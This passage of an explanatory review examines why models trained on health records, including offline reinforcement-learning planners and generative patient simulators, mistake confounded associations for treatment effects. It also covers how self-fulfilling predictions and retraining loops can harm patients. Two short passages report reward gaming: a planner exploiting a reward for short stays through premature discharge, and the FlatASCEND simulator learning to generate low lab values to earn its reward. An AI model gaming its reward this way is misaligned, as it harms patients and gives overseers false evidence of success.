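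The correction may have removed some real benefit. If a drug helps and doctors tend to give it to a recognisable group of patients, a model's prediction of good outcomes for that group will include part of the drug's effect. Rhee estimates that this could hide up to 27% of the benefit. Adding that back would raise the corrected gain from 0.0033 to about 0.0045.

The loss could be larger. The paper describes the predictive features as available at admission, but an appendix suggests that they included disability at discharge and length of stay, which Rhee removed only from the policy's smaller feature set. If the model used those two features, it would have subtracted some of the benefit of hospital treatment.

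The final result also does not rule out that the policy was better than the doctors, because its interval extends to 0.0075 and includes the first estimate of 0.0069. But the study shows that a highly significant result depended on how the researcher defined the reward, and that any real gain on this scale was probably too small to matter to an individual patient.

### Why an E-value of 18.37 gave false comfort

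Researchers often use an E-value to judge whether hidden confounding could explain a result. It starts from the risk ratio, RR, which is how many times as likely an outcome is in one group as in the other. For ratios above 1,

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

The E-value is the smallest risk ratio that an unmeasured confounder would need to have with both the treatment and the outcome to explain away the whole effect. In the check-up example, people who stayed away had heart attacks at 13/7 = 1.86 times the rate of those who attended, which gives an E-value of 3.1. Health-consciousness was a confounder of this strength. People who were not health-conscious had three times the risk of a heart attack and made up four times as large a share of non-attenders as of attenders.

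Rhee calculated an E-value of 18.37 for the gain of 0.0101. An E-value concerns only confounders that nobody measured, but the registry did record the severity of each stroke. Rhee also points out that an E-value cannot reveal bias that enters through the reward. The figure is therefore less reassuring than it seems, even though few hidden traits could make both a treatment and an outcome 18 times as likely.

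The figure is also misleading because of how Rhee calculated it. A difference in reward is not a risk ratio, so Rhee converted it with the formula

RR = exp(gain / standard error).

This gives a ratio of about 9.4 for a gain of 0.06 points on the disability scale. The formula measures the precision of the study's estimate, not the size of the gain. Other ways of calculating the standard error raise the E-value to 36 or 302. Rhee acknowledges that the conversion is non-standard and probably exaggerates the risk ratio.

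Epidemiologists commonly convert a difference between averages to a risk ratio by dividing it by the standard deviation of the outcome, multiplying by 0.91 and taking the exponential. The standard deviation here was 1.7 points, which gives a risk ratio of about 1.03 and an E-value of about 1.2. The appendix to Rhee's paper reports a similarly low E-value, 1.36, for a separate analysis with a larger difference of 0.134 points. Readers given an ordinary E-value would therefore have seen that even weak hidden confounding could explain the gain. The case is better evidence against the conversion originally used than against E-values in general.

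### Why planners pick the overestimates

A model's errors do more damage when a planner picks the option with the best prediction. Suppose a planner is choosing among 25 treatments, the number in the sepsis models, and all are equally good. Each estimate of survival has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The errors average out to zero across all the treatments, but picking the treatment with the highest estimate would lead the planner to overestimate survival by about 4 points on average. With six treatments, the average overestimate would be about 2.5 points.

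Rare treatments make this worse because their estimates are less certain. In the stroke registry, doctors prescribed two antiplatelet drugs to 26,430 patients and a single antiplatelet drug without a statin to 761. Other things being equal, the random error for the rarer treatment would be about six times as large. Zhao (2026) warns in the survey *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that a learned policy may recommend rare actions where the data provide the least support.

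Something like this happened in the stroke study. Only 2.5% of patients received an anticoagulant, another type of drug against clots, without a statin. The learned policy recommended this treatment much more often for patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. Doctors had so rarely done the same that importance sampling would have relied on the equivalent of 94 of the 44,894 patients, which is why Rhee used fitted Q-evaluation instead.

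Planning over several steps can compound the error. Many algorithms calculate the value of a treatment now partly from the value of the best treatment available at the next step. If the model overestimates that later treatment, the error becomes part of the earlier estimate. Across about 450 training runs on the stroke data, the algorithms calculated gains for their own policies that were 5 to 131 times as large as those from fitted Q-evaluation.

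More data reduces random error but not confounding. If surgeons reserve an operation for the fittest patients, a model without data on fitness will overestimate the operation's benefit, however many patients it learns from. With enough data, a planner will reliably choose whichever treatment this kind of selection favours most. Conservative algorithms are only a partial defence because they mainly discourage unusual treatments, and a common treatment can be just as confounded. Zhao likewise concludes that they reduce extrapolation but cannot recover causal effects that the data do not identify.

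A planner can also exploit a badly chosen reward. Zhao notes that rewarding short hospital stays can encourage premature discharge. The planner would then send patients home too early even if the model perfectly predicted how discharge affects the length of their stay.

### Large claims from stored records

Some recent studies still report very large benefits. Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, trained policies on 18,923 intensive-care stays of patients with sepsis. They estimate a mortality of 1.38% under their best policy, compared with 6.32% under standard care. If this estimate were right, changing the doses of fluids and vasopressors would prevent 78% of the deaths expected under standard care.

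To guard against overestimates, the researchers added a "guardian" that keeps the planner close to combinations of patient condition and treatment that appear in the records. Without it, two planners that used a learned model of patients almost never agreed with the doctors' decisions. They also scored more than ten times as high as the doctors on a measure of abrupt changes in vasopressor dose. With the guardian and limits on unsafe oxygen levels and urine output, the best policy agreed with the doctors about 55% of the time and changed doses about as smoothly as they did.

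This helps with unfamiliar treatments, but not with confounded ones. In the earlier example of 100 patients who look identical in the database, both doses are common, so a guardian would allow either. The planner would still choose the low dose, treating it as the reason fewer patients died.

We can't tell from the stroke study how much of the estimated reduction for sepsis is real. Sepsis changes quickly and doctors adjust treatment many times, so there may be more room for improvement than in the choice of stroke drugs. Rhee suggests that claimed gains of 0.10 to 0.32 might shrink to between 0.001 and 0.003 under fitted Q-evaluation, but calls this speculative. The calculation assumes that the earlier studies used the algorithms' own value estimates, but Rhee's review lists them as using importance sampling or matching.

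Yan and colleagues report that their mortality estimate had a standard deviation of about half a percentage point across five training runs. This figure does not include error from confounding, because every run learned from the same doctors' choices.

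## Can a patient simulator predict what a treatment would do?

A patient simulator generates possible futures for a patient. Many recent ones learn from health records much as a language model learns from text. *TWICE* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator of the same name, trained on the intensive-care records of 127,332 patients from a single American health system. It represents a hospital stay as a chronological list of entries. Each measurement, drug order or procedure has an entry, and further entries give the size of each result and the time until the next event. The simulator learns to predict each entry from those before it.

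To make a forecast, the model starts from a patient's record so far and generates one entry after another, usually until the patient leaves hospital or dies. It repeats this to produce 50 possible futures. If the patient goes on a ventilator within a day in 10 of them, the forecast risk is 20%. These forecasts are good. On 19 outcomes, such as a fall in blood pressure or discharge from intensive care, TWICE had an average AUC of 0.836, compared with 0.834 for the best of 144 configurations trained specifically on these outcomes.

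The same procedure can simulate a treatment. The researchers write an order for a drug into the record and generate futures from that point. For comparison, they generate futures while preventing the model from generating an order for any of the drugs under test. The difference between the two sets is the predicted effect of ordering the drug now and then continuing with usual care.

### When writing in a treatment counts as an intervention

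This procedure is a version of the g-formula, a standard method of causal inference, if the record includes every confounder and some patients received the treatment while similar patients did not. If either condition fails, the model still generates futures that may look normal.

Lyu and colleagues give the example of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Doctors start one when a patient's pressure is low and not recovering. A model trained on their records may predict lower blood pressure when someone adds a vasopressor to a patient's record.

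Suppose 200 patients have the same low blood pressure on record. Their doctors can see that 100 of them are already recovering and 100 are getting worse, but nobody writes this down. The doctors give a vasopressor to 10 of the first group and 90 of the second. The drug raises the chance of a normal pressure an hour later from 80% to 90% in the recovering patients, and from 20% to 40% in the others. Of the 100 treated patients, 45 will then have a normal pressure, compared with 74 of the 100 untreated ones. A model that learned these rates would predict that the drug lowers the chance of a normal pressure by 29 percentage points. But giving it to everyone rather than no one would raise the chance from 50% to 65%.

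A generative model can also carry this error into every later entry. Ortega and colleagues described this self-delusion in models that choose their own actions, whereas here a researcher chooses the drug.

### Why realistic futures are not enough

Many tests of simulators check whether generated records resemble real ones. *Learning a patient world model for health system simulation in intensive care* (2026) describes a thorough test of this kind. Two versions of its model each generated sixteen 14-day futures for each of 670 patients. The paper compares these with the real records on how often patients started or stopped organ support, how many were receiving it each hour, how long they stayed and how many died.

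This is a sensible test for a hospital that wants to know how many ventilators it will need next week, but it would not detect the vasopressor error. In the example, patients on the drug do have lower blood pressure, so a simulator must reproduce that pattern to look realistic.

Some measures of realism are also easy to satisfy. Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *FlatASCEND*, compared their generative model with a crude one that chooses each event based only on the patient's previous event. The crude model did at least as well on all four measures of realism, in both an intensive-care dataset and an outpatient one.

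TWICE passed a harder test. Lyu and colleagues measured how much the events in a patient's real next 24 hours overlapped with those in a generated future. On a scale where 1 means the same set of events, the average overlap was 0.526, compared with 0.278 when the future was generated for a different patient. Two futures generated for the same patient overlapped by 0.522, so the real future matched a generated one about as closely as the model's own variability allowed.

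TWICE also predicts doctors' decisions well. When a patient's blood pressure first fell too low, its simulated futures predicted whether a doctor would order a vasopressor within the hour with an AUC of 0.935. But when the researchers added norepinephrine, a vasopressor, to the model's input at that same moment, the predicted chance of an adequate blood pressure within the hour fell by 1.4 percentage points (95% interval 1.0 to 1.7), although the drug should raise it.

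High agreement with clinicians' choices shows that a model has learned the behaviour policy, not that its advice would benefit patients. Any benefit has to come from the cases where the model disagrees with clinicians, and the rate of agreement does not show who is right in those cases.

### Drugs whose effects are already known

A better test uses treatments whose effects doctors already know. Lyu and colleagues chose seven clinical situations and specified in advance what each drug should do. They included side effects, a drug that should change nothing, and "opposite" treatments that should make the problem worse. The table shows some of the results as changes in the predicted probability of each outcome.

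| Situation | Order written in | Outcome | Should | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High potassium | Insulin | Next potassium result below 5.5 mmol/L | Rise | +1.8 points |
| High potassium | Potassium chloride | Next potassium result below 5.5 mmol/L | Fall | +1.3 points |
| Low blood pressure | Norepinephrine | Adequate blood pressure | Rise | −1.4 points |
| High potassium | Insulin | Low blood sugar | Rise | +3.1 points |
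| Start of ventilation | Dexmedetomidine, a sedative | Slow heart rate | Rise | +3.3 points |
| Ventilated COVID-19 patients | Dexamethasone, a steroid | High blood sugar | Rise | +10.9 points |

Potassium chloride raises potassium in the blood, so it is dangerous for a patient who already has too much. TWICE predicted that it would help almost as much as the correct treatment, probably because doctors know something about these patients that the record leaves out. Lyu and colleagues mention potassium results that doctors judge to be falsely high because blood cells burst in the sample. A doctor who orders potassium after a high result has probably dismissed that result, and the next one is likely to be normal. TWICE would then wrongly predict that the drug lowers potassium, because the record doesn't show that the doctor dismissed the high result.

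In all four situations that included an opposite treatment, the simulator failed to predict that this treatment would make the problem worse. For ventilated patients with low blood oxygen, reducing the oxygen supply appeared to help as much as increasing it.

The model did better on side effects. It predicted all four that the researchers had specified, although only two were specific to the drug. For example, it correctly predicted that propofol would raise the risk of low blood pressure, but it predicted the same for the two other sedatives. Doctors rarely order a drug for its side effects, so their reasons for ordering it have less to do with those outcomes.

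TWICE's predictions about insulin were right for one group of patients and wrong for another. Doctors give insulin to lower high potassium, and TWICE correctly predicted that this would raise the risk of low blood sugar. For patients whose blood sugar was already low, where insulin is the wrong treatment, it predicted that insulin would correct the problem about as well as sugar would. This second result may be partly due to how outcomes were counted. Only simulated futures with a new blood-sugar measurement could be used, and adding an insulin order raised their share from 35% to 41%. The oxygen result doesn't have this problem, because 98% of futures included a measurement whichever treatment was ordered.

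The inert drug was pantoprazole, which reduces stomach acid. Doctors give it to patients who are ill enough to risk a stress ulcer, so a model that treated every order as a sign of illness would predict a decline after it. Its effect on each measured value was at most 0.6 points. TWICE's errors therefore seem to depend on the link between a drug and the problem it treats, rather than on a general link between orders and illness.

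Lyu and colleagues also tried a standard decision-tree method on the same records. It wrongly predicted that norepinephrine would lower the chance of an adequate blood pressure by 14.7 points and that insulin would lower the chance of a normal potassium result by 11.0 points. A weighting method also got the effect of insulin on potassium wrong, though with a very wide margin of error. The fault therefore probably lies in what the records omit. TWICE made smaller errors, but perhaps only because it responds weakly to any order. Adding the treatment that patients actually received to the record did not clearly improve TWICE's forecasts for any of the 26 combinations of treatment and outcome that the researchers checked, and it made one clearly worse.

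### Two simulated trials

Lyu and colleagues also tried to reproduce two randomised trials. In the ROSE trial, a drug that temporarily paralyses the muscles did not change mortality among patients with severe lung failure. In the simulation, the drug changed the risk of death by 1.3 points (interval −2.6 to 5.1), which fits the trial.

In the RECOVERY trial, dexamethasone cut deaths among ventilated COVID-19 patients to 0.64 times the rate under usual care (0.51 to 0.81). The simulation gave a ratio of 0.95 (0.88 to 1.04), so it missed most of the benefit. No order in either simulation, including pantoprazole, changed the predicted risk of death by more than 2.5 points. A model that responds so little will match almost any trial that found no effect, and Lyu and colleagues accept that they cannot distinguish the ROSE result from insensitivity.

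The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model. TWICE had no access to COVID-19 test results, so the researchers identified patients from their discharge diagnoses. The simulations also covered different years from the trials and counted deaths in hospital rather than deaths by a fixed day.

### What counts as a correct answer?

Sainsbury and colleagues ran similar tests on FlatASCEND, which has 14.5 million parameters, about a fifth as many as TWICE. For each of ten comparisons, they took up to 500 patients and cut each record just before the patient first received the drug. They generated one set of futures with the drug and another with a comparator. Comparing each patient with themselves removes differences between patients, but not whatever the model has inferred from the drug itself.

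They count six of the ten effects as correct. Only four of these reflect what a drug does to the body:

- Steroids raised blood sugar.
- Diuretics lowered potassium.
- Furosemide lowered potassium more than spironolactone did.
- Warfarin raised the INR, a measure of how slowly blood clots.

The fifth was a 6.9-point rise in mortality after a vasopressor. The paper counts this as correct because it matches the records, in which sicker patients receive vasopressors, and states that it is not an effect of the drug. The same prediction would be a serious error in a planner. The sixth was a 0.4-point fall in deaths when patients with sepsis received a statin, which is close to the result of a trial that found no benefit.

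Four of the results were wrong. Insulin appeared to raise blood sugar, because doctors prescribe it to people whose blood sugar is high. Steroids appeared to increase deaths from sepsis. Anticoagulants as a group appeared not to raise the INR. In the fourth, a null control, statins should have left blood sugar unchanged but appeared to raise it slightly.

The pattern is much the same as for TWICE. Of the four drug mechanisms the model got right, three are side effects and only warfarin's is an intended effect. Three of the four errors concern what the drug is meant to change.

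Across two datasets, Sainsbury and colleagues report the expected direction in 20 of 26 comparisons, more than chance would explain. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the total includes some drug-outcome pairs that they analysed in more than one way, and none of the seven main comparisons in the outpatient data was statistically significant.

One experiment may help to tell real effects from false ones. Shuffling the entries in each patient's history before adding the drug halved the effect of steroids on blood sugar and more than halved the effect of diuretics on potassium, but left the false effect of insulin about the same. The false effect seems to be tied to the drug's name, whatever the patient's history, while the real ones depend partly on the patient's condition. The experiment included only one false effect, so it is too early to use shuffling as a general test.

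### Forty-one trial results

The most encouraging results come from outside hospitals. In *Simulating clinical interventions with a generative multimodal model of human physiology*, Lutsker, Sapir and colleagues (2026) trained a model called HealthFormer on a research cohort of about 15,000 people, with measurements of blood, sleep, diet, body composition and much else. They compared its predictions with 41 published results on drugs and exercise, mostly from single trials. For each result, they generated 200 artificial participants whose age, weight and test results matched the published averages, and added the treatment to their records.

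The predicted direction was right in all 41 comparisons, and the predicted size fell within the published 95% interval in 30 of them. The table shows two of the close matches and four of the misses as percentage reductions.

| Treatment and outcome | Published | HealthFormer |
|---|---|---|
| Ezetimibe, LDL cholesterol | 18.6% | 18.1% |
| Amlodipine, systolic blood pressure | 7.5% | 7.9% |
| Rosuvastatin, LDL cholesterol | 46% | 24.7% |
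| Atorvastatin, LDL cholesterol | 37% | 25.1% |
| Ramipril, systolic blood pressure | 2.4% | 10.1% |
| Empagliflozin, systolic blood pressure | 3.1% | 9.8% |

The score of 41 out of 41 is weaker evidence than it looks, because all 41 effects are improvements. A model that had only learned that people get better after treatment would also get every direction right. Lutsker and colleagues argue that HealthFormer has learned more than this, and the close matches in the size of the effects support their claim. But the comparisons don't include an inert drug or an opposite treatment, the tests that exposed TWICE's errors.

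The paper's methods section lists two harmful effects, a rise in long-term blood sugar on statins and a fall in "good" HDL cholesterol on beta-blockers, but neither is among the 41 results. If statins do raise blood sugar a little, FlatASCEND's null control was badly chosen, and the small rise may be partly a real effect.

The two columns in the table also measure slightly different things. The paper describes the published figures as percentage changes from baseline, while HealthFormer's figures are differences from an untreated group. Some people in a trial would have improved without the drug, so a change from baseline can overstate the drug's effect.

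Some of HealthFormer's wrong predictions have ordinary explanations. Its records do not distinguish high from low doses of statins, which would help explain why it predicted nearly the same effect for rosuvastatin and atorvastatin. Confounding may account for others. Lutsker and colleagues suggest that the model overestimates the effects of drugs such as empagliflozin, a diabetes treatment, by attributing to them other improvements that happen at the same time.

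HealthFormer probably had an easier task than TWICE. A statin can nearly halve LDL cholesterol, and the cohort data often included cholesterol levels from before treatment, so doctors' choices about whom to treat would have to bias the data very strongly to make statins appear to raise cholesterol. In intensive care, a patient's condition can change within minutes for unrecorded reasons, and one drug order may make only a small difference.

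Lutsker and colleagues also tested HealthFormer on 200 people from a six-month nutrition trial. Its predictions of how each person's diastolic blood pressure would change had a correlation of 0.78 with what happened. But the model made these predictions using glucose readings, diet logs and any clinic measurements from during the six months. Across the six outcomes with enough data, the average correlation was 0.64 when the model received everything and 0.39 when it received only the measurements from the start of the trial. Neither figure measures the effect of the diet, because the test does not show what would have happened to the same people on a different diet. Lutsker and colleagues describe HealthFormer's predictions as associational.

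### Editing a measurement is not a treatment

Some demonstrations change a fact about the patient instead of adding a treatment. If a researcher raises the age in a record, a good simulator will generate more illness. This shows that the model has learned how older patients fare, but doctors can't change a patient's age, so the result is not evidence about what a treatment would do.

The same problem can be harder to see when a treatment exists. HealthFormer's records did not include CPAP, a machine that keeps the airway open during sleep, so the researchers simulated it by reducing the recorded number of breathing interruptions by 75%. The model then predicted lower blood pressure, blood sugar and blood fats over the next year. But people who breathe well at night differ from people who don't in many other ways. In a separate test, HealthFormer predicted waist circumference from a similar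 breathing measure alone, and its predictions closely followed the population averages (correlation 0.91). Reducing the recorded interruptions may therefore lead the model to predict the future of a slimmer person, even though CPAP would not make the patient slimmer.

A simulation can also produce a plausible pattern without working as intended. HealthFormer predicted that daily walking would lower blood pressure more than walking three times a week, and that walking three times a week would lower it more than walking once, as one would expect if more walking helps more. But according to the methods section, the researchers represented daily walking by 10 entries a month and three walks a week by 12. If those numbers are right, the model predicted a larger benefit from fewer recorded walks.

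In models of this type, a causal mask stops the model from looking ahead in the record during training. HealthFormer has one, but the mask has no bearing on whether the model's predictions are interventional. A claim that a simulator such as EHRWorld is causal therefore needs separate evidence. *Medical world models* describes EHRWorld as combining a consistent patient state with predictions over long periods. Both are useful, but a simulator could keep a patient's state consistent for weeks and still link vasopressors with falling blood pressure.

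### Planning with a simulator

Reviews of the field are cautious about such claims. Fan and colleagues' collection of 300 sources includes 14 studies that met their strict definition. They added 271 of the sources separately, largely as background, so the other 286 did not all fail the definition. To meet it, a study had to test a learned model of how a patient or environment changes over time and show at least one of several abilities. Simulating a treatment was only one of these, so meeting the definition is little evidence that a model can predict treatment effects. Fan and colleagues conclude that most current studies are retrospective, limited to one task or preclinical.

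*Medical world models* points out that what happens to patients in health records reflects access to care, coding habits, how closely patients are monitored and clinicians' behaviour, as well as disease. It also warns that a policy trained in a faulty simulator can amplify the simulator's bias. MedDreamer, one of the systems it describes, learns to recommend treatments from a mixture of real and simulated patients. The simulated patients can make training more efficient, but they add no new evidence about what a treatment does, because they come from a model of the same records.

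Other systems include a language model. In MeWM, the cancer system described earlier, a model that handles images and text proposes the treatments to simulate. Its medical knowledge could be a safeguard, since it might keep potassium chloride off the list for a patient with high potassium. But it would not correct the ranking of the remaining treatments, because that ranking depends on the simulated outcomes. *Medical world models* notes that in such a system, an error in the simulation can carry directly into the decision.

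Sainsbury and colleagues found that optimisation can also damage the simulator itself. They tried to improve an early version of FlatASCEND, trained on diabetes records, with direct preference optimisation, which developers commonly use to steer language models towards preferred answers. The reward depended on simulated laboratory results. Before this extra training, the model predicted the expected direction of effect in three drug comparisons. Afterwards, it got all three wrong. In one comparison between two types of diabetes drug, the odds ratio rose from 0.98, in line with trial evidence, to 2.03, in the wrong direction. The model had learned to earn its reward by directly generating low future laboratory values for treated patients.

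## What can go wrong when such a model guides care?

A wrong prediction harms a patient only if it changes what somebody does. The decision it changes determines how bad the harm is, who suffers it and whether anyone notices.

### Discharging patients too early

If a planner has learned that patients do well after going home, it will recommend discharge for people doctors would have kept in hospital. The patients most at risk are those sicker than their records suggest, such as someone with normal test results who still can't stand up or eat.

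Patients whose risk is low because of their hospital care are also in danger. In *The Risks of Risk Assessment*, a review of how doctors misread risk scores, van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025) call such figures risks "under current care". The low death rate of pneumonia patients with asthma was an example.

A hospital would soon notice a planner that sent everybody home, because patients would come back within days, but a smaller error could go unnoticed for a long time. Suppose a hospital discharges 1,000 patients a month and readmits 100 of them. The planner adds 50 early discharges, and 10 of these patients return who would otherwise have stayed well. Readmissions rise to 110, but the monthly figure often varies by about 10 by chance. Patients who die at home or go to another hospital may not appear in the readmission figures. Meanwhile, managers would see shorter stays and more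 free beds.

### Withholding a treatment that the sick receive

Van Geloven's group give an example from PREDICT, a model that estimates the five-year risk of cardiovascular disease and was built on the records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes blood-pressure medication, the model estimates a risk of 15%. If the user changes only the medication entry to "no", the estimate falls to 11%.

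A planner that compared these two figures would take her off the drug. The gap probably exists because people on the medication have had high blood pressure in the past, which raises their risk and which PREDICT doesn't include. Fitting the model only to people who don't take the drug would not help. It would again give about 11%, because those people are healthier to begin with.

The people harmed would be those with the strongest reasons for treatment. The harm might take years to appear, and a heart attack in a 75-year-old smoker would not surprise her doctor, who could not tell that the drug would have prevented it. If many such patients stopped their medication, their heart attacks would be recorded among untreated people, which would narrow the false gap between treated and untreated patients and improve the model, but only because patients had been harmed.

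A risk score can also lead doctors to withhold a treatment that isn't one of its inputs. British GPs use QRISK3, which estimates cardiovascular risk over ten years, to help decide who should start a statin. Its developers did not account for people in the data who began taking statins during those ten years. As van Geloven and colleagues point out, a person may therefore have a low score because similar people later took statins, and the GP may then decide not to prescribe one.

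### Spending effort on what careful people do

In the check-up example, a planner paid for 500 extra appointments that prevented no heart attacks. Suppose the health service funded them by closing a stop-smoking clinic that prevented five heart attacks a year. Heart attacks would rise from 100 to 105 a year, which is well within normal variation. Nobody could identify the five people the clinic would have saved, and they would probably come from the less health-conscious half of the population.

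The programme could look successful throughout, because attendance would go up. Zhao notes that systems that send patients messages or reminders often learn from short-term behaviour, and that improving that behaviour may not improve their health. For example, rewarding a system for getting patients to take their medicine ignores whether the medicine helps them.

These errors can also reinforce themselves. If a planner gives a group fewer resources, the group will show less benefit, which seems to justify giving it even less. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which a group can disappear from the training data because earlier decisions caused fewer and fewer of its members to be sampled.

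### When a prediction makes itself come true

A model can also cause harm when its original predictions were correct. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer but wants to spare some of them the side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts survival over six months from how fast a tumour is growing, then reserves radiotherapy for the patients with the best prognosis.

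Suppose a hospital gives radiotherapy to the patients a model predicts will live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops giving them radiotherapy. But their tumours respond better to it, so the hospital now withholds treatment from the patients who would benefit and treats those who don't. More of the patients with fast-growing tumours die, as the model predicted, so the model seems to work well.

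The paper also tests many combinations of group size and treatment effect in a numerical experiment. In one, the treatment multiplies the odds of survival by 2.5 in both groups. The table shows this case for 200 patients, half with a good prognosis and half with a poor one.

| Policy | Survivors, good prognosis | Survivors, poor prognosis | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 73 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.57 |
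| Treat only those with a good prognosis | 73 of 100 | 38 of 100 | 0.68 |

The new policy causes 22 more deaths, but the model's AUC rises. With only two groups, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors who had a good prognosis and the share of deaths that were among people with a poor one. The new policy raises the first share from 55% (73 of 133) to 66% (73 of 111) and the second from 60% (40 of 67) to 70% (62 of 89).

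The hospital had treated everyone, so there was no confounding in this example, and 73% and 60% were correct predictions of survival with treatment. The mistake was to assume that patients who do badly with treatment gain little from it.

The paper proves that the model's AUC can't fall if a hospital reserves a treatment for patients with a good prognosis and the treatment harms neither them nor patients with a poor prognosis. This holds however accurate the model was at the start. The proof assumes that the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one, that the model divides patients into two groups, and that the mix of patients stays the same. Real hospitals are more complicated, so the result shows that a rising AUC can accompany harm, but not how often it does.

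A model that helps patients can appear to become less accurate. Suppose that, without treatment, 30% of a high-risk group and 10% of an equally large low-risk group would have a heart attack. A hospital uses a model to find the high-risk group and gives them a drug that halves their risk to 15%. The two groups' risks are now closer, so the model's AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56. If the hospital judged the model by its AUC, it might withdraw it, and the high-risk group's risk would return to 30%.

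Calibration, or whether the predicted percentages match actual outcomes, gives a better warning. In the table, the model predicted that 60% of the poor-prognosis group would survive, but only 38% did. The paper proves that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, either treatment did not change or the change made no difference to survival. But the usual response to poor calibration is to update the model. If the hospital changed the prediction to 38%, the model would pass both tests and the hospital would keep withholding the treatment.

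### The same prophecy without a computer

Doctors have long worried about self-fulfilling prophecies in intensive care. After a cardiac arrest, many patients remain in a coma, and doctors may withdraw life support if they expect a poor outcome. *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* examined 2,391 such patients, of whom 1,431 died after doctors limited or withdrew life support. A panel of 38 experts reviewed these deaths and judged that 913 of the patients (63.8%) had had some chance of recovery.

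This is expert opinion about something nobody can now observe, and "some chance" may often have meant a small one. But there is other evidence that early pessimism can be wrong. *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments*, a scoping review of patients with severe brain injuries, mentions patients who recovered well after doctors delayed withdrawing treatment to allow organ donation. It also cites a study in which 14.5% of patients who arrived with the lowest possible score on a standard coma scale had a favourable outcome six months later. The Neurocritical Care Society recommends waiting at least 72 hours before deciding to withdraw treatment.

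A model trained on these records would learn that patients with certain early signs nearly always die. It could not learn how many would have died if treatment had continued, and its forecasts might encourage doctors to withdraw treatment sooner. Researchers can avoid the problem by studying places or periods in which doctors continued life support. *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) used this design at several centres.

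### Retraining on the model's own results

Hospitals change over time, so developers often retrain their models on recent records, which may already reflect the models' own advice.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, simulated this with 130,000 intensive-care admissions from hospitals in New York and Boston. Their models predicted death or acute kidney injury, which ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) specifies as events within five days of admission. The researchers then simulated staff responding to the predictions. They varied how often staff followed the model and how well the resulting care worked, and they tested three scenarios:

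- A hospital used a mortality model and then retrained it once. With the model set to detect 90% of deaths, its specificity, the share of survivors whom it correctly left unflagged, fell by 9% to 39%.
- A hospital used a kidney-injury model and later built a new mortality model. The new model's specificity was 8% to 15% lower.
- A hospital used both models at once. Each reduced the effective accuracy of the other by 1% to 28%.

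Retraining does damage here because successful care hides the danger. Suppose that under ordinary care, 40 of 100 patients with a warning sign would die, compared with 10 of 100 without it. A model flags the patients with the sign, staff give them extra care, and only 8 of them die. A model retrained on the new records will learn a risk of 8% with the sign and 10% without it. This is the same error as in the asthma case, but here the first model's success caused it.

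If the hospital trusted the retrained model, it would stop the extra care and 40 of the next 100 patients with the sign would die. Retraining on those deaths would bring the alert back, and the hospital could keep alternating between giving the extra care and stopping it. According to *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026), a theoretical paper, the standard proofs that repeated retraining settles down require that changes in the model affect the data only weakly. Here the effect is strong, since following the model's advice cuts the death rate from 40% to 8%.

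Stable predictions aren't necessarily good either. The hospital in the table that withholds treatment from patients with a poor prognosis could retrain its model every year and get the same 73% and 38% each time, and 22 patients in every 200 would keep dying unnecessarily.

A later review, *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), describes a study of such feedback loops in which retraining on a hospital's full history was more robust than updating with recent data only. The example suggests why. If the hospital pooled its original records with an equal number of new ones, the risk with the warning sign would be 24%, still well above 10%. But this protection weakens as records of successful care build up, and after 15 further batches of the same size, the two groups would look equally safe.

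Hospitals can't simply stop retraining, because retrained sepsis models did better than unchanged ones in the same review's simulations of sudden shifts such as the COVID-19 pandemic. Vaid and colleagues found no updating method that worked in every situation. They suggest that hospitals may have to record when staff use a model, so that later developers can tell which outcomes it influenced.

The size of the losses depends on how effective Vaid's group assumed the care was and how often they assumed staff followed the model, and hospitals seldom know either in advance. The group also simulated only models that make yes-or-no predictions from tables of intensive-care data. A planner that recommends treatments could behave differently, and perhaps worse, because its advice affects care more directly.

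### Would a clinician catch the mistake?

Developers often present clinicians as the safeguard. *Treatment Recommendations for Clinical Deterioration on the Wards* describes models that recommend treatments for hospital patients who are getting worse, and it envisages clinicians keeping the authority to decide.

A doctor's review of the model's advice should catch blatant errors. A doctor is unlikely to send home a patient who can't stand, or to give potassium to someone who already has too much. Review is less likely to catch bad advice that falls within normal practice, such as a slightly lower dose of a vasopressor, because nothing about it would look wrong. It may not help at all when the model's output matches what doctors already believe. A doctor who thinks treatment is futile for patients with fast-growing tumours will see a forecast of early death as confirmation.

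Clinicians can also defer to an algorithm when their own judgement would have been correct, which *From Algorithm to Bedside* calls automation bias. The opposite problem is alert fatigue, where staff start to ignore warnings because they see so many. Zhao warns that both can cause harm even when the model is accurate.

Good oversight can also hide a model's faults. Suppose a planner recommends discharge for 100 patients. Doctors agree in 80 cases and overrule it for 20 patients who look unwell. Of the 80 discharged, 4 have to come back, and 10 of the 20 who stay would have had to come back if they had left. In the hospital's records, only 5% of patients discharged on the model's advice returned, but the figure would have been 14% if the doctors had always followed that advice. A hospital that took the 5% as proof of safety might stop having doctors review the model's recommendations, even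 though their review had kept the rate low. Zhao recommends that studies state when clinicians can overrule a system and how the analysis treats those cases, because the studies are testing the joint policy of clinician and machine.

### What has happened so far

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers applied an ordinary statistical model to the records of more than 17 million adults in Britain to find characteristics associated with dying of the disease. After adjustment for other factors, smokers appeared to be at lower risk. The researchers warned against reading their results as causal, but according to van Geloven and colleagues, policymakers did so at first, and France nearly left smokers out of its policies for shielding vulnerable people.

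One likely reason for the odd result is that the model also adjusted for lung disease, which smoking causes, and so left out part of smoking's harm. This error differs from a behaviour-dependent shortcut, but the case shows how a misread association can come close to changing national policy, even when the researchers who reported it have published a warning.

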